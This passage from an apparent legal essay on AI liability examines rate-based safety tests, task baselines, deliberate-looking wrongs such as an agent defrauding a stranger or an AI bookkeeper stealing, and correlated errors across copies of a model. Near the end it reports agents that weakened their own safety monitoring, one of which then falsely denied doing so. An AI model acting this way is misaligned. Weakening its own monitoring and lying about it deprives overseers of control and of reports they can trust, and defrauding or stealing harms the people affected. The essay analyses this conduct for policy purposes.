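Ramakrishnan's second objection is that a general-purpose model may have no sensible comparison group. In one of his examples, an AI assistant that runs a smart home malfunctions and the house burns down. In another, someone asks a coding agent to build a replacement for a banned video site, and the agent fills the new site with illicit pornography it fabricated. No group of people does either job in the same way, so there is no human accident rate to compare against.

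Comparing the model with other AI systems raises further questions about what to compare. The comparison could include only models with the same architecture, or only those that use the same amount of computing power to answer. It could cover every kind of work the models do, or just the task that went wrong. Many agents also combine one company's model with another company's software for using tools, and it seems odd to judge the company that made the model by the other company's work. Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to settle these questions.

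The most promising reply is to set a baseline for each task. A general-purpose model that reads a mammogram is doing the same job as specialised software, and a court could hold it to the same standard. A state can also make a task measurable by restricting it, as Utah did in its pilot by limiting the task to a list of drugs and a fixed set of checks. Ramakrishnan himself accepts that statistical baselines are more helpful for narrow models.

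Comparing an AI with people task by task has limits. If a regulator tested a model exactly as safe as people on 200 tasks, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it would fail about 10 of them by chance. Some harm also falls outside any task. Ramakrishnan describes an agent that is supposed to buy supplies for a party and instead defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. There is no useful fraud rate for human party planners to compare it with, and the agent wasn't planning the party when it committed the fraud.

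For products that combine several companies' work, a legislature could choose to apply the test to the product as the customer bought it. That choice would be somewhat arbitrary, but so are many legal rules, such as a speed limit of 30 rather than 32. Companies would at least know in advance what the test will cover. The rule would not settle how to divide the blame, so a court would still have to examine what each company did.

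### Wrongs that look deliberate

Suppose 1 in 10,000 human bookkeepers steals from a client each year, and 1 in 20,000 copies of an AI bookkeeper does. The AI passes a rate test because it steals at half the human rate. Yet no court would excuse a human thief because other bookkeepers steal more often, and the AI's victim loses just as much money as a human thief's victim.

We tolerate some car crashes because nobody can drive without any risk of one, but people can keep accounts without stealing. An economist might still treat theft by software as another malfunction, with a frequency and a cost. A business could reasonably compare bookkeepers that way when deciding which to hire, but the comparison is a less convincing reason to deny compensation to a client whose money was stolen.

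A court can treat such conduct differently without deciding whether AI is conscious. Ramakrishnan argues that an agent able to pursue goals can have an intention in the sense that tort law requires. The harder problem is that negligence law generally gives no remedy for purely financial loss to a stranger. If a careless developer releases an agent that commits fraud, the victim may lose her case before the court considers whether the developer met the standard of care, in which case the agent's accident rate would be irrelevant. He favours a broader duty of care that would close this gap by requiring developers to take care that their agents do not do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them.

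An agent's misconduct can also distort its measured accident rate. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, an agent that weakens its own monitoring makes other incidents less likely to be counted.

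### The same error in every copy

A model's blind spot affects patients at every hospital that uses it, not just those whose scans one radiologist reads. In the London trial, a mild example, an outdated threshold caused too many recalls at both services at once.

Shared errors also weaken the protection of a second opinion. If each human reader misses 10 per cent of cancers and their errors are unrelated, a pair of readers will miss only 1 per cent. Suppose a model misses 8 per cent. A second copy of it will miss the same cancers, so replacing both readers with the model would multiply the missed cancers by eight, even though the model had a lower error rate than either reader in a rate test.

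Human errors overlap too, so the real difference would be smaller. But Kelly and colleagues found that people and software make partly different mistakes. In their simulation, one human reader and the software together found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two had found. A rate test should therefore measure the whole arrangement a hospital plans to use, as well as the software alone.

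Correlated errors can also leave victims without compensation under any standard. Suppose an AI prescribing company has insurance that pays up to $10 million a year, and each injured patient loses $100,000. The policy covers 20 unrelated injuries in a year, which total $2 million. If one faulty update injures 200 patients in a week, they lose $20 million, and half of that goes unpaid if the company has no other money. Averaged over ten years, 200 injuries come to 20 a year, so a rate test would treat this company the same as one that injures 20 patients every year. A legislature could require insurance in proportion to the number of patients that a single update can reach.
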